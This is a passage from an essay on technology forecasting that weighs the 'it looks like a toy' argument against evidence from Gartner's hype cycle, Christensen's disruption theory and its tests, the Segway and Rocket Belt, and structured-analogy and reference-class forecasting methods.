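If six in ten stay down, four in ten recover, a much higher rate than 2.6 per cent, but Gartner had already selected these technologies. For its 2020 chart, it chose 30 from more than 1,700 candidates because they seemed likely to give companies a large competitive advantage within five to ten years (Gartner, 2020). A product that people laughed at from the start is therefore unlikely to appear. According to Gerard, the smartphone first appeared in 2006, when it was already recovering from a peak that no earlier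 chart had recorded.

"Mainstream" is also a much lower standard than "transformative". Gartner's 2020 chart included health passports, the phone apps that people in China and India had to show to enter public places during the pandemic. Hundreds of millions of people were using them, and Gartner expected them to reach the plateau in under two years. China dropped most of its health-code checks at the end of 2022. A study that counted users in 2021 would have recorded a major success, even though little of that use remained by 2023.

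Disappearing from the chart does not prove failure either. Gartner's analysts have at times limited entries to three years to make room for new ones, and they removed "big data" while companies were still investing heavily in it. Gartner says on its website that some innovations "fall off along the way", but does not say there how many. It also says that innovations commonly take three to five years to pass through the cycle, but speech recognition took much longer.

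Gartner's placement of technologies on the curve is a matter of judgment. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a method of generating power from gasified coal, they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended an explicit mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and again found results that did not fit its reports. Mullany's and The Economist's figures depend on the same placements, so they are rough estimates of what happened to technologies that once excited a group of business analysts.

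Seven years is also a short time to judge an energy technology. Solar panels were still an expensive source of electricity in 2009 but became one of the cheapest over the next decade.

### Products that stayed small or took decades

Dean Kamen unveiled his invention the Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, in December 2001. He told Time magazine that it "will be to the car what the car was to the horse and buggy", and he expected to be making 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. By the time production stopped in 2020, the company had sold about 140,000, or fourteen weeks of that planned output. The machine worked as he had described, but it cost about $5,000 and was awkward on both pavements and roads. It found a modest market among police forces and tour companies.

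Manufacturers began promoting 3D television heavily in 2010, after audiences had filled cinemas to watch the film *Avatar* in 3D. The American sports broadcaster ESPN opened a 3D channel that year and closed it in 2013. By 2017 LG and Sony, the last large makers offering 3D sets in the United States, had dropped the feature. The sets worked, but most viewers did not want to wear glasses to watch television at home.

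The videophone looked like the same kind of failure for about forty years. AT&T showed its Picturephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair and began a commercial service in 1970 that attracted only a few hundred subscribers. The essayist Gwern, in *Timing Technology*, recalls that people used to say this was because nobody wanted to put on make-up before a call. In 2012 he watched his aunt use an iPhone to video chat with her daughter half a continent away, and concluded that the early videophones had simply not been good enough.

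Virtual reality is harder to classify. Gwern dates the idea to the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough to make it usable. Nintendo's Virtual Boy, a 1995 games console with a headset-like display, lasted less than a year. The headset maker Oculus later revived the field, and Facebook bought it in 2014 for about $2.3 billion, by Gwern's figure. Oculus's founder, Palmer Luckey, said that someone could have built his headset in 2008 for about $500, but nobody had been paying attention. If he was right, inadequate hardware delayed the technology for decades, and neglect then delayed it for a few more years. Headsets have since become much better, but they are still mainly a games product.

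How often a toy becomes a transformative technology depends partly on when the counting stops. The videophone was a failure in 1975 but a feature on ordinary phones by 2012. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm where Dixon works, said in 2014 that the internet ideas of the 1990s had all been correct and "just early". Gwern partly agrees. He found that researchers at the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s had foreseen much of the digital life of the next two decades, but that other people, who got the timing right, usually made the money. Nobody could disprove a claim today that 3D television is "just early", so a forecast that a toy will succeed needs a date before anyone can score it.

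The success rate also depends on whether one counts products, companies or ideas. Gwern quotes Michael Wolfe's joking pitch for Google as the world's twentieth search engine, built when most of the others had been abandoned as money-losers. An investor, who cares about companies, would count one enormous success and many failures. Someone forecasting how people will find information would count web search as an idea that succeeded, and would get a much higher success rate from the same history.

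Each of these four products had wealthy or influential backers as well as critics, which is why their histories are easy to find. Gadgets that reviewers mocked, no large company supported and few people bought are much harder to trace, and there may be thousands of them.

### Mockery as a selling point

Without a count of failures, people can use the toy argument to defend almost anything. Richard Woodall makes this complaint in *Kids' Stuff*, an essay published in Real Life twelve years after Dixon's blog post. He calls the slogan "rhetorical ju-jitsu" because it seems to turn any criticism, such as a scornful article, into further proof that the project is ahead of its time. He also disputes Dixon's account of how the leading internet companies changed. He argues that Facebook and Google beat a range of companies offering similar services, and did not win because their rivals misunderstood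 them.

Woodall was writing about cryptocurrency and web3, its promoters' name for a proposed new internet built on blockchains. Many of these projects could do very little at first and depended on a large group of investors staying confident, so a slogan that made doubters look short-sighted was commercially useful. He thought some projects had even reversed Dixon's prediction by starting with something that looked like a toy and assuming it would therefore become the next big thing. His examples include the Bored Apes, cartoon pictures sold with blockchain certificates of ownership. Their makers had raised around $300 million through a register of land in a virtual world that they had not yet opened.

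Gerard objects to a similar use of the hype cycle. Bitcoin's supporters, he writes, regularly use the chart after a setback to argue that recovery comes next. But nobody in the trough yet has evidence that a technology will recover, and most new technologies fail.

If this kind of salesmanship works, investors who follow the toy argument should make it less reliable by rewarding products that look like toys. In the earlier invented example, 8 winners and 300 of the 990 other technologies were toy-like. Suppose founders learn that investors like toys, and 300 more of them give unremarkable products a playful design and start quoting their critics. The 8 winners are now among 608 toy-like technologies instead of 308, and a toy-like technology's chance of being a winner falls from 2.6 to 1.3 per cent.

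Defenders can reply that this misuses the argument, since Dixon and Graham both attach conditions to it and neither treats ridicule as sufficient. On this reading, the slogan means only that people shouldn't reject something because it looks silly, and Woodall's criticism applies to promoters who leave out the conditions.

Gwern offers a different defence, arguing that somebody has to keep trying ideas that have failed because nobody can know in advance when one will become practical. Almost any good idea can also be made to sound bad. Most of those who try again will lose money, but society benefits from the few who happen to try at the right time. Bitcoin is one of his examples. Earlier online currencies had failed or been shut down, and by his account almost every digital-currency enthusiast who read the proposal mocked it.

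Like Graham's rule, this supports small bets on many unpopular ideas rather than confidence in any one of them. Bitcoin's success only partly supports the defence, because its designer proposed it as electronic cash and it became a large speculative asset that few people use to buy things.

The hype cycle's origins suggest that early users' experience is a better reply to mockery. Gerard traces the chart to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who was advising computer departments on which new technologies to trust. Fosdick looked for early users who could say from experience that "it works, because it worked for us", rather than assuming that a technology would recover once the publicity faded.

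## Why do some toys improve while others stop?

Most toys probably stay toys, so a forecaster needs a way to identify the ones that will improve. Some improve because early customers pay for better versions, and others because of progress in a different industry, such as cheaper chips. Others stop because they reach a physical limit or need a part that nobody has invented yet. The best-known account is Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, which Dixon drew on for his 2010 blog post, but the theory explains more about why companies fail than about why products improve.

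### Two lines on a graph

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) plots the performance a technology supplies and the performance a typical buyer can use against time. Both usually rise. If the performance supplied rises faster, weak products catch up with what buyers need, as in Dixon's account, and products that were already good enough become better than most buyers need. Those buyers then start to choose by other qualities, such as size or convenience.

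Suppose a product supplies S, buyers need D, and the two grow by g and h a year. The number of years until they meet is:

T = ln(D ÷ S) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g has to be larger than h.

Christensen's main evidence came from hard disk drives. He built a database of every model introduced between 1975 and 1994. In 1974 a typical mainframe, the largest kind of business computer, came with about 130 megabytes (MB) of disk storage, and that amount grew by 15 per cent a year. The capacity of the 14-inch drives that mainframes used grew by 22 per cent a year. At those rates, if drives exactly met buyers' needs in one year, the drives sold fifteen years later would hold about 2.4 times as much as buyers then needed.

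Between 1978 and 1980, several new companies brought out 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 MB. Mainframe makers had no use for them because they wanted 300 to 400 MB. But the makers of minicomputers, which stood beside a desk, had never been able to fit 14-inch drives into their machines, and they bought the small drives even though each megabyte cost more. (Computer History Museum's *1979* also reports this higher cost.) The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew by more than 40 per cent a year, while the capacity minicomputer users needed grew by 25 per cent. By the mid-1980s the drives were good enough for smaller mainframes. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model, and all of them eventually left the industry.

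The formula gives a later date, around 1990, because a 40 MB drive that improves by 40 per cent a year takes about ten years to reach a need that starts at 300 MB and grows by 15 per cent a year. The dates differ because the formula uses the average buyer's need, and the least demanding mainframe customers could switch years before the typical one.

The same thing happened again when the company Seagate introduced 5.25-inch drives in 1980. Christensen compares typical drives from 1981:

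| | 8-inch drive (minicomputers) | 5.25-inch drive (desktop computers) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |

A minicomputer maker would have been foolish to buy the smaller drive, but a desktop computer maker had little choice. Seagate later made the same mistake as the established firms. Its engineers showed customers a working 3.5-inch drive in early 1985, but the customers wanted 40 to 60 MB and the drive held only 20, so the executives cancelled it. A new company, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives mainly for portable computers and had $113 million in revenue in its first year. Seagate did not ship its own until 1988, the year 3.5-inch drives reached the capacity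 desktop users needed.

Christensen found that old and new companies improved their 8-inch drives at almost the same rate. The new companies' advantage was that they had customers for a weak product. For forecasters, the most useful part of the theory is that a product that is worse on the main measure can survive long enough to improve if somebody wants it for another reason. But the theory does not explain the rate of improvement, such as why disk capacity grew by 40 per cent a year rather than 4. Part of the reason is that large companies paid for the research. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing one new type of recording head.

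The early car was an expensive luxury, so it does not fit the pattern of a cheap, inferior product that gradually improves. The Model T fits better, since Ford sold it for $850 in 1908 and for under $300 by the mid-1920s. But by 1908, wealthy enthusiasts had already paid for more than ten years of development.

### Tests of the theory

In *The Disruption Machine*, a New Yorker article, the historian Jill Lepore (2014) called Christensen's book "a set of handpicked case studies" (reprinted in e-Literate) and argued that the cases were less tidy than he had made them. She pointed out that Seagate was still a leading company long after it had supposedly fallen victim to disruption (Slate, 2014). Computer History Museum's *1996* supports her, since only Seagate and one other of the five largest drive makers of 1996 were still in business in 2015. Christensen's chapter says only that Seagate was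 late with one product, but the example shows that a company can be late and recover.

Another problem is that the shape and vertical axis of his graph vary between publications, as *Is Technological Trajectory Disruptive?* (Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa, 2013) found.

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on all 77 examples from Christensen's first two books. They asked roughly 80 experts whether each case had four features: the leading companies were improving their products, the improvement went beyond what customers needed, the companies were able to respond to the newcomer, and they floundered anyway. When experts on the same case disagreed, the researchers accepted the answer that favoured the theory.

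Even so, only seven of the 77 cases, or 9 per cent, had all four features, according to King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017). Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) reports that the leaders were improving in 53 cases but went beyond customers' needs in only 17. King adds that the leaders could not have responded in almost 40 per cent of cases, and that they kept their position in almost 40 per cent.

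Critics of the study can fairly say that few cases will ever meet four conditions at once. If the conditions were unrelated, four or five of the 77 cases would have met all of them by chance. Seven cases (9 per cent) did, which is only slightly more, so there is little sign that the conditions occur together as a causal theory requires. The 9 per cent is also not a success rate for predictions. To calculate one, a researcher would take only the cases that met the first three conditions and count how often the leaders then floundered.

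The experts thought that existing products had become better than most customers needed in 17 of the 77 cases. Many of the newcomers in the other 60 cases still did well, so a new technology can succeed while its rivals still have room to improve.

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2011) studied every technology that companies had ever sold in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and painkillers, instead of choosing examples. They found 36 technologies, counting each scientific principle as one, so incandescent bulbs and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are separate entries. They use the term "lower attack" for a technology entering a market with worse performance than the leader on the main measure. This is close to what people mean when they call something a toy because it doesn't work well enough yet.

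In the working-paper version, Sood and Tellis (2010) reported that 17 of the technologies (47 per cent) entered this way and that six of those later overtook the leader. That success rate, about one in three, is much higher than any plausible rate for toys in general, because the sample contains only technologies that reached the market and most mocked gadgets do not rest on a new scientific principle.

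Several of Sood and Tellis's results contradict Christensen. Established companies introduced slightly more than half of the inferior technologies, and 88 per cent of these technologies cost more than the leading one when they appeared. The few that started out cheaper were more likely to overtake the leading technology, as Christensen's theory predicts. For most markets, Sood and Tellis lacked data on performance per dollar. This matters because the 5.25-inch drive was cheaper than its rival per drive but more expensive per megabyte.

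The study also found that most technologies improve in bursts with long gaps between them. Gas-discharge lighting made no progress for almost twenty years, lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, and then improved enough to regain it. Someone who had given up on it after ten flat years would have been wrong. The study's lighting data have a similar problem because they stop in 2000, when LEDs had been on sale for about thirty years and incandescent bulbs still dominated. LEDs have since largely replaced those bulbs in ordinary lighting, so at least one technology that looked like a permanent niche product was just slow to improve.

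Christensen answered his critics in a December 2015 Harvard Business Review article with Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald. The three complained that people had misunderstood the theory and applied it too widely. By their definition, a disruptive product starts either with the least demanding customers in an existing market or with people who previously bought nothing. They said Uber did neither, because it offered a better service to people who already took taxis. They also accepted that some disruptive products fail.

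The narrower definition makes the theory easier to test but less useful to a forecaster, because it no longer implies that a particular product will win. The definition also leaves room for reinterpretation. Christensen predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed, but King reports that Christensen later classed it as disruptive to personal computers rather than to other phones.

### Improvement from other industries

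Sometimes a product improves with little work from its maker because its parts are improving. Christensen writes that the price of a megabyte of disk storage fell by about 5 per cent every quarter for more than twenty years. At that rate, the price falls by about 98 per cent in twenty years. Companies whose products were held back by the cost of storage could wait for disk makers to bring it down.

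The 1.8-inch disk drive, for example, appeared in 1992, and its largest early use was in portable heart monitors. In 2001 Apple built the first iPod around a 1.8-inch drive that held 5 gigabytes. The people who sold drives for heart monitors didn't have to foresee portable music players. Virtual-reality headsets similarly benefited from smartphones, whose makers had driven down the price of small screens and motion sensors.

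Mobile phones depended even more on other people's progress. Evans describes the car phones of the late 1940s, which filled the boot of a car and could handle only dozens of calls at once in a city. Turning these into a mass-market product, he argues, required small, cheap computers and a new way of sharing radio frequencies. In December 1947, engineers at Bell Labs had described the basic idea of a cellular network, which reuses the same frequencies in different small areas, in an internal memo. Evans therefore slightly overstates the case when he says that no one could have begun this work in 1948. But the engineers had no practical way to pass a call from one area to the next until electronics improved, and commercial cellular service began only about thirty years later.

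Outside improvement is harder for a forecaster to use because rival products can use the same parts. Better batteries and motors could have revived sales of the Segway, a self-balancing scooter that had sold poorly. Instead, they made it possible to build a simple electric kick scooter for a few hundred dollars, and from 2017 rental companies put large numbers of these on city streets. Predictions of small electric vehicles in cities were therefore right unless they specified the Segway.

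### Video games and graphics chips

If enough people enjoy a toy, its sales can also pay for its development. The clearest example is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that Evans credits to video games. Researchers now use GPUs for machine learning, in which computers learn from data instead of following rules that programmers write.

To draw a moving scene, a computer calculates the colour of a very large number of points many times a second, using nearly the same arithmetic for each one. A GPU therefore contains many small units that do these calculations in parallel. Players kept buying new graphics cards to get better pictures, and with millions of customers, chip companies could afford to design a new generation every year or two.

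Training a neural network also means doing the same simple multiplications and additions on huge tables of numbers. In 2007 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, a set of programming tools that made it much easier to use its GPUs for work other than graphics. Five years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network to recognise objects in photographs, using 1.2 million images and two gaming graphics cards. Training took five to six days. In that year's main image-recognition contest, their system had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

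This example shows that one component of a toy can become important elsewhere, though it is often used to defend toys in general. Video games remained games, and most parts of a console, such as the controller, had no second use comparable to the graphics chip's. Someone who predicted in 1995 that games would transform the economy would have picked the right industry but misunderstood why it mattered. The transfer also took luck and money, because neural networks happened to need the same kind of arithmetic as graphics, and Nvidia spent years adding features that few gamers wanted.

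The other products in this section also had early customers who paid for improvement. Minicomputer makers paid for better small disk drives, and rich motorists paid for better cars. The customers don't have to be serious, but they do have to keep buying. 3D television failed because its customers stopped.

### The Wright Flyer and the Rocket Belt

Evans explains why the Wright Flyer of 1903 led to a major technology and the Bell Rocket Belt did not. In his view, the Flyer was a breakthrough that engineers could build on with better materials and more powerful engines, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel only six years later. The Rocket Belt, a backpack of the early 1960s, lifted its wearer on jets of steam for 21 seconds. Evans thinks it could not be improved in the same way because it burned almost a litre of fuel a second. He estimates that a half-hour flight would need almost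 two tonnes.

The real problem is far worse, because the belt has to lift its own fuel. A hovering rocket burns fuel in proportion to the weight it is holding up. Suppose, in round numbers, that the pilot and the empty belt weigh 110 kg and that 25 kg of fuel lasts 21 seconds. The weight at take-off for a flight of t seconds is then:

take-off weight = 110 × (135 ÷ 110)^(t ÷ 21)

| Length of flight | Fuel if the burn rate stayed the same | Fuel if the belt also lifts the fuel |
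|---|---|---|
| 21 seconds | 25 kg | 25 kg |
| 1 minute | 71 kg | 87 kg |
| 5 minutes | 357 kg | 1,940 kg |
| 30 minutes | 2.1 tonnes | 4.6 million tonnes |

So almost two tonnes of fuel would give about five minutes of flight, even if the larger tanks and engine weighed nothing. Each extra 21 seconds multiplies the take-off weight by about 1.23. A fuel twice as good would double the flight time, but the weight would still grow exponentially with each further increase. Evans is right that seeing this limit needed no hindsight, since any engineer could have done the calculation in 1962.

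An aeroplane avoids most of this problem because its wings produce lift as it moves forward, so its engine needs to produce much less thrust than the aeroplane's weight. Adding fuel still makes the aeroplane heavier, but the extra range is worth the weight until the fuel load becomes large.

Evans's claim that the Flyer's future was "entirely clear" in 1903 is less convincing. Even Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic two years earlier, and some experts doubted the aeroplane's uses for years after the first flight. An informed person could have known in 1903 that no law of physics prevented a bigger and faster aeroplane. That was a reason to expect some improvement, but it did not show how much. Piston engines eventually reached their limit, and cheap mass air travel needed the jet engine, which Evans agrees that people might not have predicted in 1903.

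A physical limit can also rule out one way of reaching a goal while leaving others open. Evans says that sixty years of work had extended rocket pack flights from 21 seconds to about 30. Packs with small jet engines, which take oxygen from the air instead of carrying it, can fly for several minutes. They are still expensive novelties, but they show that the Rocket Belt's limits did not rule out jet packs that fly for more than a minute.

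### Waiting for parts

Some products have no fundamental flaw but arrive too early. Evans's examples are the virtual reality of the early 1990s and two pocket computers from the same period, the Apple Newton and the IBM Simon. Chips were improving so steadily that people could be fairly sure pocket computers would work one day. In such cases, he says, "the roadmap told you to work on something else". That is sensible advice for a company, but a forecaster would still want to record that the product was coming.

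In other cases nobody knows when, or whether, the missing part will be invented. Evans's example is Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the Maxim machine gun, who wrote that by the late nineteenth century he had solved everything about flight except the engine. His steam engines were too heavy for their power, a problem the petrol engine later solved. Evans says that hoping for an unknown invention "is not a plan", so he does not count it as a path to improvement.

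Maxim's account of his own failure is doubtful, however. In 1894 he tested an enormous steam-powered aircraft on a track in Kent, with guard rails to hold it down, and it produced so much lift that it broke one of them. He had enough power to leave the ground but no good way to control the machine in the air. The Wright brothers worked on control first, with gliders, and then built a petrol engine of about 12 horsepower with their mechanic, Charles Taylor. Petrol engines also existed in Maxim's day, since Karl Benz had patented his motor car in 1886. Even an expert inventor's statement that only one part is missing is therefore weak evidence, because he may not have noticed a second missing part.

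LEDs are a clearer case. Red ones went on sale in the 1960s and earned money for decades as indicator lights. But lighting a room with white light required a bright blue LED, which several large laboratories tried and failed to make. Shuji Nakamura, an engineer at a small Japanese company, produced one in 1993. A forecaster in 1985 could have named the missing part but could not have said when anyone would make it.

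An approach can also stop improving before it reaches its goal. In 2020 Evans thought this might have happened to driverless cars, writing that "We might now be Hiram Maxim". Machine learning had taken them from not working at all to working fairly well, but he thought the last 10 per cent might take 90 per cent of the effort and might need a different approach.

That October, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By the spring of 2025 it was selling about 250,000 rides a week in several American cities. By contrast, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, fourteen months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

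Evans was too pessimistic if the goal was a taxi that drives itself around a city. If the goal was a car that people can buy and send anywhere without a driver, his doubt was still partly justified in 2025, because Waymo worked only in areas it had mapped in detail, and its staff advised the cars remotely in situations the software could not handle. In 2020 people used "driverless car" for both, so a forecast that did not specify which could not be clearly right or wrong.

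### Technologies that start in large institutions

Some important technologies are never widely seen as toys. Dixon wrote in 2010 that the next big thing "always" starts out looking like one, but *Inside-Out vs. Outside-In* (Dixon, 2020) describes two routes by which people adopt new computing technologies. "Outside-in" technologies begin with hobbyists and other people on the fringes. They need little money or formal training, and their value can stay unclear for years. Dixon's main example is social media. Its early users mostly wrote about niche subjects and their daily lives, and many sophisticated observers thought it was a toy or a fad.

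"Inside-out" technologies begin in established institutions because they need a lot of money and specialist knowledge. Dixon puts smartphones and cloud computing in this group, along with machine learning, which university and corporate laboratories pioneered. He says most people would see the value of such technologies before they exist, as it was easy to imagine uses for machines that could learn to behave intelligently.

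This concession removes several of the biggest recent technologies from the toy argument. It also means that a lack of mockery is not a bad sign for a technology that needs a large laboratory. But the two groups are sometimes hard to separate. Evans lists the iPhone among the products that looked like impractical toys, while Dixon thinks it was obvious that people would want a cheap, easy-to-use computer in their pocket. Both may be right, since people can want the finished product and still laugh at the first version.

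Machine learning benefited from work outside the field, because the Toronto researchers used chips whose development gamers had paid for. Dixon similarly says that mobile phones, social media and cloud computing reinforced one another. Phones put computers in the hands of billions of people, social media gave them a reason to use the phones, and cloud computing let the services grow.

### Questions for a forecaster

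Someone who wants to know whether a particular toy will improve can ask:

- On which measure is it too weak, and how far is it from being useful?
- Who will keep buying it in the meantime, and what do they like about it?
- Which of its parts are improving for other reasons, and would those parts help a rival just as much?
- Does each further gain cost about the same as the last one, or does the cost multiply, as it did for the Rocket Belt?
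- Has anybody made every essential part, even a bad version?
- If it worked well and cost little, what would people have to do differently in order to use it?

AT&T's Picturephone service of 1970 cost $160 a month, and a call used about a hundred times as much network capacity as an ordinary one. Almost nobody kept paying for it, so it had too few customers to fund better versions. But no physical barrier prevented video calls, all the essential parts existed, and chips and networks were improving for other reasons. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that AT&T's product would fail and that video calling would spread later through another company's product.

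The date would have been much harder to predict, as Gwern found with technology forecasts in general. If the cost of carrying data had halved every three years, carrying a video call would have cost the same as carrying a 1970 voice call by about 1990; if it had halved every five years, by about 2003. Skype, which already offered free internet voice calls, added video in 2006.

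## What can a historical analogy tell a forecaster?

A historical analogy supports a forecast when the new case shares the causes of the old outcome. The car became important after engineers made it more reliable and manufacturers made it cheaper, so another expensive, unreliable machine may also become important if somebody can improve it in the same ways. The fact that people laughed at both machines is much weaker support for the forecast.

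### Shared causes

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) examined how people interpret comparisons such as "a battery is like a reservoir". They take it to mean that both store energy and release it to power something else. Pointing out that both are often cylindrical would not strengthen the comparison. Gentner concluded that an analogy carries over the relations between things but not their individual attributes, such as shape.

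People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When they hear that an atom is like the solar system, they infer that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, as the sun is heavier than a planet, but not that the nucleus is hotter. Mass helps determine which body orbits which, and temperature does not. Some comparisons, such as saying that a sunflower looks like the sun, match attributes but no relations. Gentner called this a "mere appearance match".

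The toy argument is close to a mere appearance match. A forecaster can check this by removing a feature from the old story and asking whether the outcome would change. Ford could still have built the Model T if nobody had ever called the car a plaything, but most American families could not have bought a car if prices had stayed as high as they were in 1900. A falling cost per unit of performance may therefore support a forecast, because it can bring a product to the threshold price at which a new use becomes worthwhile. It supports the forecast only if people want the product at the lower price.

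A feature can also be a useful sign of an outcome without causing it. A falling barometer does not cause a storm, but people trust it because they have compared many readings with the weather that followed. The word "toy" could be a similar sign, but nobody appears to have compared many technologies called toys with what became of them.

Gentner's theory describes how people understand analogies, but an analogy that fits together well can still be wrong. Planets stay in orbit, but by the physics of 1911, an electron circling a nucleus should have lost energy and fallen in almost at once. Her encyclopedia entry, *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), therefore tells readers to check that an inference does not contradict what they already know about the new case.

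The entry also describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's 1966 argument that in a fruitful scientific analogy, the parts of the two cases correspond and causal relations connect the parts within each case. Someone who compares chatbots to cars must therefore show both that, say, a falling price made cars spread and that price plays the same role for chatbots. Even the first claim is hard to establish, because American incomes, roads and petrol supplies all changed in the same years, and there is no way to observe the 1910s without the Model T.

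People also tend to recall cases that look similar, even when other cases would make better analogies. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, who gave people scenarios with the same underlying plot as films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to argue by analogy. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film. Only 30 per cent did so when it lacked that resemblance. Someone who hears a chatbot called a toy will probably think of other technologies that were called toys before thinking of technologies that improved for similar reasons. Experts are better at recalling cases with the same structure, at least in their own field.

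### Forecasts from structured analogies

Officials at the United States Environmental Protection Agency once approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, partly because they thought the site was like Milford Haven in Wales. They looked at no other port, and Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

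Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, use this example in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), the working paper for a study they published three years later. They suspected that people usually stop searching once they find an analogy that supports the forecast they already favour. Their method tries to prevent this in five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation.
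2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which possible outcome of the new situation best matches how the old case ended.
5. The administrator applies a fixed rule. In the study, the outcome of the case with the highest rating became the forecast.

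The researchers tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and gave the experts three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports the main results, and the working paper gives the rest.

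| Basis of the forecast | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% | 97 |
| Expert thought of one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Expert thought of two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. If the method made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would appear about one time in 25. A single analogy added very little, since experts who tried the method but could think of no similar case were still right 34 per cent of the time.

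The fixed rule also helped. In 22 cases, experts made forecasts that contradicted the analogies they had just listed, and these forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time. Applying the rule to those experts' analogies gave the right forecast 45 per cent of the time. Neither working with colleagues nor long experience in managing conflicts improved accuracy. Confidence may also be a poor guide. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that, in a related study of experts' unaided forecasts, 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and 35 low-confidence ones were right 41 per cent of the time.

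These results come from a small study, and the 60 per cent figure is based on only 23 forecasts. The researchers also did not assign experts to methods at random, so the people who thought of several analogies may simply have known more about that kind of dispute. If so, making a less knowledgeable person list more cases would not help. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, found that role-playing the dispute was more accurate than structured analogies, with 62 per cent of forecasts correct compared with 45 per cent.

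All eight cases were conflicts, and none involved forecasting how a technology would develop. The experts only had to pick from a short list of outcomes, while a technology forecaster also has to say how much will change and by when. Forecasts based on experts' own experience, or that of people close to them, were right more often (49 per cent) than those based on second-hand accounts (37 per cent). Forecasters today know the car of 1900 only from second-hand accounts, and many such accounts of early technologies contain invented quotations.

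A little evidence comes from other fields. Green and Armstrong cite a test on two products in which structured use of past cases predicted sales during promotions no better than an expert buyer did. They also cite an experiment in which 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first thought about similar past tasks were less overoptimistic and twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted.

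### Choosing a reference class

Reference-class forecasting uses the whole range of outcomes among similar past cases instead of the closest case alone. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to illustrate the idea with his own mistake. While working with a small team on a new course for Israeli high schools, he asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, who had long experience of such projects, how similar teams had done. The member said that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought that this team was probably weaker than average, and it ended up taking eight years.

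The experienced man already knew all this when he gave his own estimate of 30 months or less. He had been thinking about the team's plan rather than how such plans usually turned out.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large transport projects. A forecaster collects the cost overruns of similar finished projects, then adds enough to the new project's budget to have covered the overrun in a chosen share of them. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and a consulting firm advised the British government to add 40 per cent to a rail project's budget for a 50 per cent chance of staying within it, or 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. This works fairly well for railways because there are many of them, their costs are on record, and most people agree on what counts as a railway.

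New technologies lack all three advantages. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn pointed out that any single thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes, which can have different success rates. A forecaster could have put ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, among technologies that enter a market with worse performance than the leader. About 35 per cent of those later overtook the leader in Sood and Tellis's study. Another forecaster could have treated it as an over-promoted technology heading for a slump, from which about four in ten recover by The Economist's estimate. A third could have put it among products called toys, for which nobody has a figure. The outcomes also differ, because a technology can recover from a slump without overtaking anything, and it can do either without changing the economy.

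The 35 per cent figure is based on only 17 technologies. If those were a random sample of a larger class, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that class's success rate would be about 17 to 59 per cent. A narrower class, such as software that entered with worse performance, would resemble ChatGPT more closely but contain fewer cases, so the interval would be wider.

Since no rule settles which class is right, each side can choose one that suits it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examined historical arguments that AI must soon transform society, and found that people can likewise choose which curve to fit to a long stretch of history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks technological progress as a whole has been exponential since before there were humans, and he expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the 2040s. Much of his data came from the forecaster Theodore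 Modis, who thinks the same history looks like the middle of an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling.

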